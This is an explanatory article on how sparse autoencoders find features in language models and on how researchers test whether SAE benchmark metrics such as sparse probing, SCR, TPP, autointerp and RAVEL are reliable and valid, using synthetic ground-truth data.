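# How to judge interpretability metrics when a model's true features are unknown

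## Why features are scored by proxy, and what a good proxy must do

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the work on language models assumes that a model represents concepts (French text, the name of a city, a closing bracket) as directions in the space of its internal numbers. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is one of the most popular tools for finding these directions. No list of the correct directions, or true features, exists for a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's output against one. Instead, they compare SAEs by proxy metrics, which are scores they can compute without the true features and use as a stand-in for how well an SAE recovered them. Researchers also need to test whether a proxy metric is trustworthy, which is a separate question from whether a particular SAE is good.

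### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google that researchers often use to test SAEs, this vector has 2,304 entries.

A feature is a direction in this space that stands for one concept the model uses. On the usual picture, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trace back to small toy networks, the activation vector x is a weighted sum of such directions:

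x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n

Here w_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how much of that feature is present in the current input. Most f_i are zero, because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

The number of features can exceed the number of dimensions, a condition called superposition. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features must then overlap, and a readout along one direction picks up traces of others. For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the second feature is on, with value 1, a readout along the first direction gives −1/2 instead of 0. Replacing negative numbers with zero (a ReLU) removes that error. But if the first and second features are both on with value 1, the readout along the first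 direction gives 1/2 instead of 1, and a ReLU doesn't change positive numbers.

Superposition loses little information as long as few features are active at once. In the smallest case, where two features share one dimension, Shi and colleagues report that a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both as they become rarer, while every purely linear decoder misses at least half. Superposition could also explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons poor units of study.

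### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives it in two equations, one for the encoder and one for the decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the value of one latent, the SAE's basic unit. To compute it, the encoder takes the dot product of x with that latent's row of W_enc and adds a bias. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. A latent is active, or fires, when its value is above zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by that latent's column of W_dec, called its decoder direction, and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Ideally, each decoder direction matches one feature, and each latent fires when its feature is present. There are usually far more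 latents than dimensions in x. In the SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma-2-2b, z has 32,768 entries and x has 2,304. The average number of nonzero entries in z per input is called the SAE's L0, and it is 50 or 100 in four of these SAEs.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small over a very large number of activation vectors. In the standard form the loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z_1| + |z_2| + …)

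The first part of the SAE's loss is the squared reconstruction error. On its own, this error is no guide to features, because an SAE with two latents per coordinate, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, could copy every vector exactly without finding any features. The second part, the L1 penalty, pushes latents towards zero, and λ sets how strongly.

L1 is a stand-in for L0, which is awkward to train on directly since a count of nonzero entries does not change smoothly. It has a side effect. Suppose one latent with a decoder direction of length 1 ought to fire at value a. The value of z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2, so the latent fires too weakly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) lists this shrinkage among its reasons for dropping the L1 term altogether. Much of the later work on SAEs consists of other ways to enforce sparsity, and six types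 recur in the tests of metrics:

- A standard SAE uses a ReLU for σ and the L1 penalty.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at k and leaves squared error as the whole loss.
- A BatchTopK SAE, the subject of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complex input can have more active latents than a simple one. Outside training it switches to one fixed threshold, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, so that an input's latents do not depend on its neighbours in the batch.
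- A JumpReLU SAE passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise; Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient.
- A Matryoshka SAE, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trains nested sets of latents together (say the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768), and each set has to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it.
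- A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the input, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder, where a TopK SAE chooses all its latents at once. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out the procedure, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies it to features arranged in a hierarchy.

TopK and BatchTopK can differ only slightly in which latents they keep. Suppose k is 2 and a batch holds two inputs, with latent values 5, 4, 3 on the first and 2, 1, 0.5 on the second. TopK keeps the two largest values on each input, which are 5 and 4 on the first and 2 and 1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. Both have an average L0 of 2. Deciding which method finds better features takes a fairly sensitive metric.

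### Why nobody can look up the answer

Researchers can record x exactly, but not how the model divides it into features, because the same vector can be written as a sum in many ways. The vector (1, 1) may be one unit each of two features along the axes, or about 1.41 units of a single feature along the diagonal, and the vector alone doesn't show which. There is also no design document to check, because the features came from training rather than from a programmer's choices.

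Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) write in *SAEBench* that the field's core challenge is not knowing how to measure how good an SAE is. Without labels, they write, the field settled on measuring and optimizing sparsity, and most papers on new SAEs reported only whether reconstruction improved at a given sparsity.

An SAE's training loss can fall while its recovery of features gets worse. SAEBench describes one way this happens, called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire on that word. But the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and leave the first latent off. The reconstruction is as good as before with one fewer active latent, so the SAE looks better on the standard measures, even though its "starts with S" latent does not fire on a word that starts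 with S.

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that no single metric was enough, so they built SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations released in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. It covers reconstruction, sparsity and several practical tasks, such as predicting a label from a few latents. Chanin calls it the de facto standard.

The target of all these scores is somewhat loosely defined. In his introduction, Chanin refers to the "true features" of a language model, but he defines SAE quality as the degree to which latent directions align with "semantically meaningful features". These may differ, because a model could rely on a distinction that people have no word for. And as Shi and colleagues point out, a verbal description can fit a feature well even if the network does not use that feature. A metric built on human labels is biased towards features people can name, and it may give an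 SAE no credit for recovering the others.

### Judging an SAE and judging a metric

We judge an SAE by scoring it with a metric. To judge the metric itself, we apply it to a set of SAEs, called a panel, and study the pattern of scores. Researchers who study explanation methods for image classifiers call this meta-evaluation. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer et al., 2023) defines it as "the process of evaluating the evaluation method".

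Checking a new metric by whether it favours sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that everyone regards as good is circular, because their reputation came from earlier metrics. Agreement may mean only that the new metric shares the faults of the old ones. Avoiding this circularity requires some fact about the SAEs that does not come from a proxy, for instance that two of them are the same SAE, that one has had more training, or that a researcher built the data and knows which features are in it.

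Progress on SAEs comes in small steps. Someone changes the sparsity penalty or the activation function and reports a gain on the proxies, and others build on the new version. Chanin argues that these steps add up if the proxies rank SAEs well. Otherwise, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones. His May 2026 paper audits six metrics from SAEBench, which he helped create, to see how well they do this.

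### The five properties

Chanin's audit starts from five properties that a good proxy should have even though a language model's true features are unknown. The training seed fixes the random choices made while an SAE trains, and the evaluation seed fixes those made while a metric scores it, such as which texts or latents to sample. A variant is one architecture or setting within a panel, and a snapshot is a copy of an SAE saved partway through training.

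| Property | What Chanin requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks ground truth | The score goes up with true quality, wherever true quality is available | Train SAEs on synthetic activations built from known directions, and compare the metric's ranking with the ranking by true recovery |
| Increases through training | The score does not systematically decline as training goes on | Score the snapshots of one SAE in order and see which way the scores run |
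| Low reseed noise | The same SAE on the same data gets the same score whatever the seed | Score one fixed SAE several times, changing only the evaluation seed, and measure the spread |
| Discriminative | Differences between SAEs are much larger than the metric's own jitter | Divide the spread of scores between variants by the jitter between snapshots of one variant |
| Internally consistent | The ranking survives a change between settings that ought to be interchangeable | Rank one panel at two such settings and compare the orders |

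No single panel of SAEs can serve for all five, because measuring reseed noise requires scoring one SAE many times, checking against ground truth requires SAEs whose quality is known, and testing discrimination requires SAEs that differ from one another.

The properties fall under two older concepts from psychological testing, validity and reliability. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable test gives consistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) states that a metric must be reliable to be valid, though reliability alone does not make it valid. Reliability is attractive because researchers can test it without knowing the right answer.

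Checking whether a proxy tracks ground truth tests its validity directly. Checking whether its score rises during training tests validity indirectly, because it assumes that training improves the features. Training lowers the loss, but in feature absorption a lower loss comes with worse features. A score that falls during training therefore strongly suggests a problem with the proxy but probably doesn't prove one.

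A metric with low reseed noise has what psychologists call test-retest reliability. Internal consistency is also mostly a matter of reliability, but checking it can reveal a failure of validity. If a metric ranks a panel in opposite orders at two settings, the ranking can reflect quality at no more than one of them.

Discrimination is harder to classify, but it counts as reliability. Classical test theory splits a score into a stable part T and noise, and defines reliability as the share of the total variance that comes from T. Chanin's comparison of spread and jitter measures something close to this. But T is whatever the metric measures repeatably, which need not be what the metric was meant to measure.

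A noisy metric is a less serious problem for a user than one that measures the wrong thing, because averaging can fix only the noise. Averaging over S evaluation seeds divides the variance from reseeding by S, so anyone with enough computing time can make that variance small.

### Metrics that pass some tests and mean nothing

Invented metrics are a quick way to see why the list needs to be as long as it is. Let the first return the number 7 for every SAE. Its reseed noise is exactly zero, better than any real metric can manage, and no change of settings upsets its ranking because it has none. It never declines during training either. It is useless because it separates nothing. (On a loose reading it even satisfies the first property, as a constant never goes down when quality goes up. The property has to mean that the score actually rises.)

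A metric that counts the tokens used to train an SAE can't distinguish between SAEs with equal training, which are the ones researchers want to compare. Chanin trained each of the four SAEs in one of his panels on 1.5 billion tokens, so all four would get the same score. The metric has this flaw even though it is free of noise and rises through training more smoothly than any score in SAEBench.

A third sort of metric is a fixed arbitrary function of the SAE's weights. Chanin notes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would pass his tests of noise and discrimination while measuring the wrong thing. Whether it would pass depends a little on the function and the panel. Suppose someone assigns a fixed random sign to every entry of W_dec and sums the signed entries. The total differs between SAEs and should drift only slowly between late snapshots, so it looks discriminative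 in a panel with one training run per variant. If each variant is trained from several seeds, the total should no longer look discriminative, because two runs of the same variant will differ about as much as two runs of different variants. The average encoder bias is harder to rule out this way. Different architectures may well settle on different typical biases whatever the training seed, and the average would then separate variants reliably even though no one has a reason to think a higher value is better.

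Adding a tiny multiple of the average encoder bias to the token count gives a metric that would have four of the five properties without measuring features. It rises through training, does not change with the evaluation seed, tells equally trained variants apart, and has no settings to disagree about. Only a comparison with ground truth would reveal the problem, and a real language model's true features are unknown.

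A proxy that tracks ground truth can still be too noisy to rank SAEs reliably. If a score equals true quality plus normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the metric is valid on average. But when two SAEs differ in true quality by 0.01, scoring each once ranks the better one higher only about 53% of the time. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take averaging over about 540 evaluation seeds per SAE.

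### Precedents in language benchmarks and explainable AI

Chanin takes the format of his list from *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021). The paper was written when models had begun to match or beat human scores on popular language tests while still failing simple cases. Bowman and Dahl set four criteria for a benchmark: it should be valid, its answers should be reliably correct, it should have the statistical power to detect differences that matter, and it should not favour systems with harmful social biases. Statistical power is closely related to discrimination. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of the remaining errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes far more test questions to detect. Bowman and Dahl said they knew of no simple test for validity. They also had an answer key, however imperfect, for every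 question in a benchmark, while SAE researchers have none for a model's features.

Work on saliency maps is closer to the SAE case. A saliency map estimates how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's decision, and the true contributions are unknown. Formal requirements are not enough to identify good maps because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, giving every pixel the same relevance satisfies several proposed axioms but explains nothing. They examined metrics that alter pixels in order of estimated relevance and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. They used one network, 10,000 test images, four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network.

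The metrics did badly. They should favour the same methods whether the most relevant or the least relevant pixels are altered first, but the two orders produced opposite rankings. When the least relevant pixels were altered first, the edge detector was among the best. When the most relevant were altered first, the top method changed depending on whether pixels were replaced with random colours or the average colour. The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the same ranking on every image, the best metric reached 0.48, below the customary minimum of about 0.65. These results came from a single model, and the authors offer them as proof that such metrics can fail, not that they always do. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted two of their reliability checks for its own metrics.

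A footnote in the same paper is directly relevant to Chanin's first property. Tomsett and colleagues first tried to make images for which the correct saliency map was known. They could do this only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to what they found with more complex ones. Synthetic ground truth for SAEs may have the same problem.

Hedström and colleagues developed MetaQuantus, a procedure for testing explanation metrics. They argue that a metric's validity can't be checked directly, because the explanations it scores can't be checked either, but that a researcher can disturb the inputs or the model and see how the metric changes. The metric should barely change after a minor disturbance, which leaves the classifier's predicted label the same, but should change after a disruptive one, which alters the label. To disturb the network's weights, for example, they multiply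 them by random noise centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for a minor disturbance and 2.0 for a disruptive one. They then average four measures of the metric's steadiness and reaction into a score between 0 and 1.

Ten metrics scored between 0.48 and 0.70 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of them, which measures how complex an explanation is, shares a weakness with the invented constant. Its ranking of explanation methods did not change under minor disturbance, but it rated the disrupted explanation as worse than the original in only 23% of cases in one test and 12% in the other. If the metrics had been judged only on how steady their rankings were, this one would have been at the top, even though its scores shifted more clearly under minor disturbance than those of any of the other nine.

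Chanin also tests whether a metric's score falls when an SAE is damaged, although he doesn't list this separately among his five properties. He adds four control SAEs to the synthetic panel, three of them copies with shuffled or randomized weights and one built to be perfect. A metric that tracks ground truth should score the three damaged copies below the trained SAEs and the perfect one above them.

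## What the metrics under test compute

A metric may depend on an SAE's encoder, its decoder or both. In one test from his audit of damaged SAEs, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2b, so that each latent fired exactly as before but added another latent's direction. The scores for sparse probing, its variant sae-probes and automated interpretation stayed the same to within noise, so these metrics depend only on the encoder, and an SAE could do well on all of them with a meaningless decoder. The scores for Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL collapsed, because these metrics also use the decoder.

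Chanin's audit tests these six metrics. It also records reconstruction, which depends on both halves, as a reference.

### Reconstruction

Mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activation vectors. Explained variance puts this on a scale that doesn't depend on how large the activations are:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect SAE gets 1, and an SAE that outputs x̄ for every input gets 0.

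Some errors in x̂ matter more to the language model than others, so SAEBench also measures the effect on the model's predictions. A model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The researcher measures this loss with the activations untouched (H_orig), with x̂ in place of x (H*), and with zeros in place of x (H_0). The score, called loss recovered, is

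(H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

If the three losses are 2.5, 2.8 and 12.5, the score is (−9.7)/(−10) = 0.97. The model typically gives the correct token about 26% less probability when the loss rises by 0.3, even though the score is close to 1. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much that most SAEs score well by comparison. SAEBench also reports the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with and without the SAE.

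Karvonen and colleagues compute loss recovered on 3,200 web-text sequences of 128 tokens each. They regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own latent. It would then reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing about the model.

### Sparse probing and sae-probes

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French, using texts that people have labelled. The researcher averages each latent over the tokens of a text, so each text becomes a list with one number per latent. The researcher then finds the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it. Next, the researcher trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability,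 to predict the label from those k averages alone. Researchers call this kind of classifier a probe, and the score is its accuracy on texts not used in training.

SAEBench uses 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts per task, with k set to 1, 2 or 5. At k = 1, an SAE scores well if a single latent tracks the concept. If several latents each cover some of the French texts, the SAE's score should be low at k = 1 and recover at k = 5. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on raw entries of the activation vector instead of latents and got an accuracy of 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b.

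The 35 tasks come from five datasets: biographies labelled by profession, Amazon reviews, European Parliament proceedings in several languages, computer code from GitHub, and news articles. Each task is a yes-or-no question about one class.

The sae-probes variant has 113 tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected them for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to test whether probes on SAE latents could beat ordinary probes on raw activations. On the whole, the SAE probes did not. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* package on PyPI adapts the paper's code to score other SAEs. The questions are more varied than those in the original metric, and include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether an athlete plays basketball.

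The procedure also differs. Kantamneni and colleagues use only the latents at the last token of each text, by which point the model has processed all the relevant information. They put an L1 penalty on the probe's weights and choose its strength by cross-validation, training the probe at each of ten strengths on part of the training data and keeping the strength that does best on the rest. They report AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Chanin's noise tables give accuracy instead.

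Chanin cites more datasets and cross-validation as the two main advantages of sae-probes. His appendix compares 113 tasks with SAEBench's 5, but 5 is the number of datasets. SAEBench draws 35 tasks from them, so sae-probes has about three times as many tasks.

Both versions under-penalize latents that fire too often. Chanin points out that a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent. A latent that fires strongly on French and weakly on Spanish can still be a good French detector once the probe learns to ignore weak values.

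### Spurious Correlation Removal

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCR and TPP. Each metric deletes some latents and measures the effect on a probe. SCR automates an earlier method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those that seem irrelevant to its task.

Suppose the task is to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The researcher trains a probe on a biased set that contains only male professors and female nurses, so the probe usually learns to use both profession and gender. The researcher then tests it on a balanced set, which also contains female professors and male nurses, so relying on gender causes mistakes. If the SAE has separate latents for gender, deleting them should make the biased probe more accurate on this set.

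To find the gender latents, the researcher trains another probe to detect gender and gives each latent a an attribution score:

I(a) = (d_a · p) × (mean of z_a on female biographies − mean of z_a on male biographies)

Here d_a is the latent's decoder direction and p is the gender probe's weight vector. If d_a · p is 0.5 and the latent averages 2.0 on female biographies and 0.4 on male ones, its attribution is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. A latent that fires equally on both gets 0, however closely its direction matches the probe. The N latents with the largest absolute attributions form the set L to delete. Chanin's appendix gives a simpler rule that uses only the difference in means, but the SAEBench paper and the original paper both use attribution.

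Deleting a latent means setting its value to zero before decoding. The researcher then adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, x − x̂. The modified activation vector is

x′ = x − (sum of z_a d_a over the latents a in L)

The reconstruction error cancels out, so SCR doesn't directly penalise an SAE for reconstructing badly. The score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set before the deletion, and A_abl is its accuracy afterwards. A_oracle is the accuracy of an oracle probe, which the researcher trains directly on the desired concept without the bias. Suppose the biased probe gets 60% right and the oracle probe 95%, a gap of 35 percentage points. If deleting ten latents raises the biased probe to 74%, the deletion has closed 14 of those 35 points:

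SCR = (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40

If the deletion also removes information about profession and accuracy falls to 56%, SCR is −0.04/0.35, or about −0.11. The score also depends on the size of the gap. One percentage point of accuracy changes SCR by about 0.03 here, but would change it by 0.10 if the oracle probe reached only 70%.

SAEBench runs SCR on four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where the spurious signal is whether the review is positive. The original metric could use a language model to filter the selected latents. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits the filter to save money and avoid the language model's biases.

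No theory determines the right N, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should have for a concept such as gender. In their original paper, Karvonen and colleagues increased N until they saw statistically significant differences between SAEs. This makes the metric better at separating SAEs, but it isn't evidence that the differences reflect quality. The SAEBench paper focuses on N = 20, which is few enough latents for a person to reasonably inspect, while Chanin treats N = 10 as the standard setting.

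### Targeted Probe Perturbation

TPP needs only texts that each belong to one of several classes, whereas SCR needs data in which two labels are correlated, such as profession and gender. The researcher trains one probe per class on the model's activations, then selects the N latents with the highest attribution for each class. The sign of the attribution matters here, so only latents that push towards the class qualify. The researcher deletes the latents for one class, measures how much accuracy every probe loses, and restores the latents before moving on to the next class. The score is the average accuracy loss for probes when their own class's latents are deleted, minus the average loss when another class's latents are deleted.

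Here is an invented case with three professions. Each row shows the drop in accuracy after deleting one profession's latents.

| Latents deleted | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Attorney | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Dentist | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The intended drops are on the diagonal and average (0.20 + 0.14 + 0.26)/3 = 0.20. The other six average 0.18/6 = 0.03, so TPP is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The dentist latents have exactly the selective effect that TPP rewards, while the accountant and attorney latents overlap somewhat.

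An SAE can get a low TPP score in two ways. Deleting the latents selected for a concept may barely reduce any probe's accuracy, say by 0.02 for the intended probe and 0 for the others. Or it may reduce every probe's accuracy by a similar amount, say 0.20 for the intended probe and 0.18 for the others. Both SAEs score 0.02, but the first spreads a concept over too many latents and the second mixes concepts together.

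The formula in the SAEBench paper subtracts the accuracy before deletion from the accuracy after it. This would give −0.17 in the example, and better SAEs would get lower scores, but published scores use the opposite sign. A results file on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists an intended drop of 0.141 and a total score of 0.093 for a Matryoshka SAE with two latents deleted per class. The other probes therefore lost about 0.048 on average.

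SAEBench lists five professions and five Amazon product categories for TPP, but Chanin describes the default as a group of four professions and uses groups of four in his synthetic version of the metric.

SCR and TPP train their probes with the same settings, including a fixed L1 penalty and a batch size of 16, and Chanin warns that both settings affect the scores. Both metrics are fast because they don't rerun the language model after the deletion. For the same reason, they measure a latent's effect on a probe, which could differ from its effect on the model's behaviour.

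### Automated interpretation

The metrics above test an SAE only on concepts that someone has labelled. At k = 5, the 35 sparse probing tasks can involve at most 175 latents out of tens of thousands. Automated interpretation, or autointerp, instead samples latents at random and tests whether a short description can predict when each one fires.

SAEBench samples 1,000 latents that fire at least sometimes and records their values on 2 million tokens of text. For each latent, the language model GPT-4o mini receives sequences on which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a description of the latent. Some of the sequences are those on which the latent fires most strongly, and the rest are drawn at random, with a bias toward stronger firing.

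A language model judge then receives the description and 14 new sequences, shuffled and without highlights, and predicts which ones activate the latent. Two of the sequences are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two come from the weighted draw, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over latents.

This design makes low scores unlikely. If a latent fires so rarely that none of the ten random sequences activates it, a judge that always answers "no" is right 10 out of 14 times (71%). An autointerp score of 0.80 is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The score also doesn't measure what a latent does in the model, because the judge never receives the latent's decoder direction.

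### RAVEL

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether changing one fact in a model's activations leaves related facts unchanged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it to compare interpretability methods, including SAEs. Unlike SCR and TPP, it measures the effect on the text the model produces.

Suppose the target attribute is a city's continent. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the part of the activation that should encode the continent with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. If the method has found the right part, the model now answers "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", because language was not the target.

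Huang and colleagues define three scores:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the new entity's value.
- Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays correct for the original entity, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle is the mean of the two, (cause + isolation)/2.

Chanin's appendix switches two of these names, describing disentangle as the score for leaving other attributes unchanged and isolation as the combination. His numbers fit the original definition, in which disentangle is the mean of cause and isolation. For one Gemma-2-2b SAE, he reports a cause of 0.676, an isolation of 0.736 and a disentangle of 0.706, which is exactly the mean of the first two. For another, he reports a cause of 0.655, an isolation of 0.736 and a disentangle of 0.696, which is again the mean after rounding.

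An intervention that never changes the model's answers has a cause score near 0 and an isolation score of 1, so its disentangle score is about 0.5. An intervention that replaces everything about Paris with Tokyo also scores about 0.5, because its cause score is near 1 and its isolation score is near 0. A useful SAE should therefore score well above 0.5. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions for each attribute, and it scored 0.87.

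In SAEBench, the entities are cities (with country, continent and language as attributes) and Nobel laureates (with country of birth, field and gender). To decide which latents to transfer, the researcher trains a mask with an on/off switch for each latent. Half of the 7,000 training examples reward changing the target attribute, and half reward preserving the others. The researcher copies the selected latents' values from one entity to the other at its final token, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. The score comes from another 3,000 examples.

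SAEBench does not add back the reconstruction error here, because doing so often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. An SAE that reconstructs badly can therefore lose points on RAVEL even if it separates the attributes well. Its score can fall below 0.5, because a bad enough reconstruction stops the model from giving either city's facts.

### The measures that the audit leaves out

Chanin leaves out three measures in the SAEBench software. The first, meta-structure, is not among the eight in the SAEBench paper, and he describes it as diagnosing structure among the latents rather than scoring quality.

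He excludes unlearning because it requires SAEs on chat models, while the other metrics and most SAE research use base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Unlearning tests whether deleting latents can remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The researcher looks for latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings. It discards any that reduce accuracy to 99% or less on unrelated questions the model could previously answer, such as questions on US history. It then reports the lowest accuracy on questions about dangerous biology among the remaining combinations.

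Chanin also excludes absorption, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure. SAEBench measures it with spelling. For each letter, the researcher trains a probe on the model's activations to detect tokens that start with that letter, and treats the probe's direction p as the true feature. Sparse probing then identifies the SAE's main latents for the letter. When a latent i fires, it contributes z_i (d_i · p) along the probe's direction, where d_i has length 1. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total from other latents with positive contributions. The absorption on that token is

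A / (A + M)

The token counts only if the probe classifies it correctly, and its absorption is zero unless M is less than x · p, the full amount in the activation vector. Suppose x · p is 10 for the token "short", the main "starts with S" latent contributes 2, and the latent for "short" contributes 6. Absorption is then 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75. SAEBench averages absorption over tokens and subtracts the result from 1, so that higher is better.

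The first release of SAEBench counted a latent as absorbing only if it supplied at least 40% of x · p. The current defaults set that threshold to zero to catch partial absorption, so even very small contributions count.

Karvonen and colleagues name absorption and SCR as the SAEBench metrics that separate architectures most clearly, with Matryoshka SAEs ahead by 30–40%. Chanin's audit tests SCR but not absorption. It therefore provides no evidence about whether the absorption result is reliable, which limits how far its conclusions apply to SAEBench as a whole.

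## Tracking ground truth on synthetic data with known features

To test whether a metric tracks ground truth, researchers make up features and generate activation vectors from them. They train an SAE on these vectors as they would on a language model's activations, without giving it access to the features, and then compare its latents with those features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a generator for such vectors and a standard set of features. Chanin's audit uses this benchmark to test sparse probing, TPP and SCR.

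### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation vector

The standard version has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature's direction d_i starts as a random vector of length 1, and a short optimization then pushes the directions slightly apart. They still overlap, because there are about 21 features per dimension. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The absolute similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

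The generator makes each activation vector in five steps:

1. It draws a normally distributed random number g_i for every feature. Each g_i mixes 25 random numbers that all features share with one that belongs to that feature alone, so the g_i are correlated. At the standard settings, the shared numbers supply about a quarter of the variance, and the correlation between two features is typically around 0.05 in size.
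2. It switches feature i on if g_i is above a threshold, which depends on how often the feature should fire. A feature that should fire on 40% of inputs has a threshold of 0.25, and one that should fire on 0.05% has a threshold of 3.29. These are the highest and lowest rates in the standard version. A few features are common and most are rare, roughly as with words in a language.
3. It applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 10,880 features. The other 5,504 belong to no tree. The generator switches off any feature whose parent is off, as "dog" should be off when "animal" is off. Siblings exclude each other, so if "dog" and "bird" are both on, it keeps one at random.
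4. It gives each active feature a magnitude c_i from a normal distribution, replacing negative values with zero. The average magnitude runs from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest. A child's magnitude also scales with its parent's. If the child's draw is 4 and the parent fires at 6 instead of its usual 5, the child's magnitude becomes 4 × 6/5 = 4.8.
5. It adds everything up, with a small constant vector b:

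x = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + … + c_16384 d_16384 + b

Step 3 would otherwise make child features too rare, so the generator raises their rates in step 2. For example, if a child should fire on 1% of inputs and its parent fires on 10%, the child's rate in step 2 is at least 10%. Each vector has 34 active features on average.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features, because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than there are true features too. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU. Chanin needed about 12 hours for each SAE he trained on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma-2-2b, so a large panel is much faster to train on synthetic data.

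### GT-MCC and GT-F1

GT-MCC measures how well the decoder directions match the true features. The researcher computes the cosine similarity between every decoder direction and every true direction, ignoring the sign. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. GT-MCC is the average similarity of these pairs.

Here is a case with two latents and two features:

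| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Latent B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A greedy method would start with the highest number and pair A with feature 1. This leaves B with feature 2, and the average is (0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.5. The best assignment pairs A with feature 2 and B with feature 1, for an average of (0.80 + 0.85)/2 = 0.825. The greedy method would make this SAE look much worse than it is. If latents could share a feature, both would match feature 1 and the average would be 0.875, which is too high.

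An SAE with random decoder directions should have a GT-MCC close to 0.15, because a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest of the 16,384 features.

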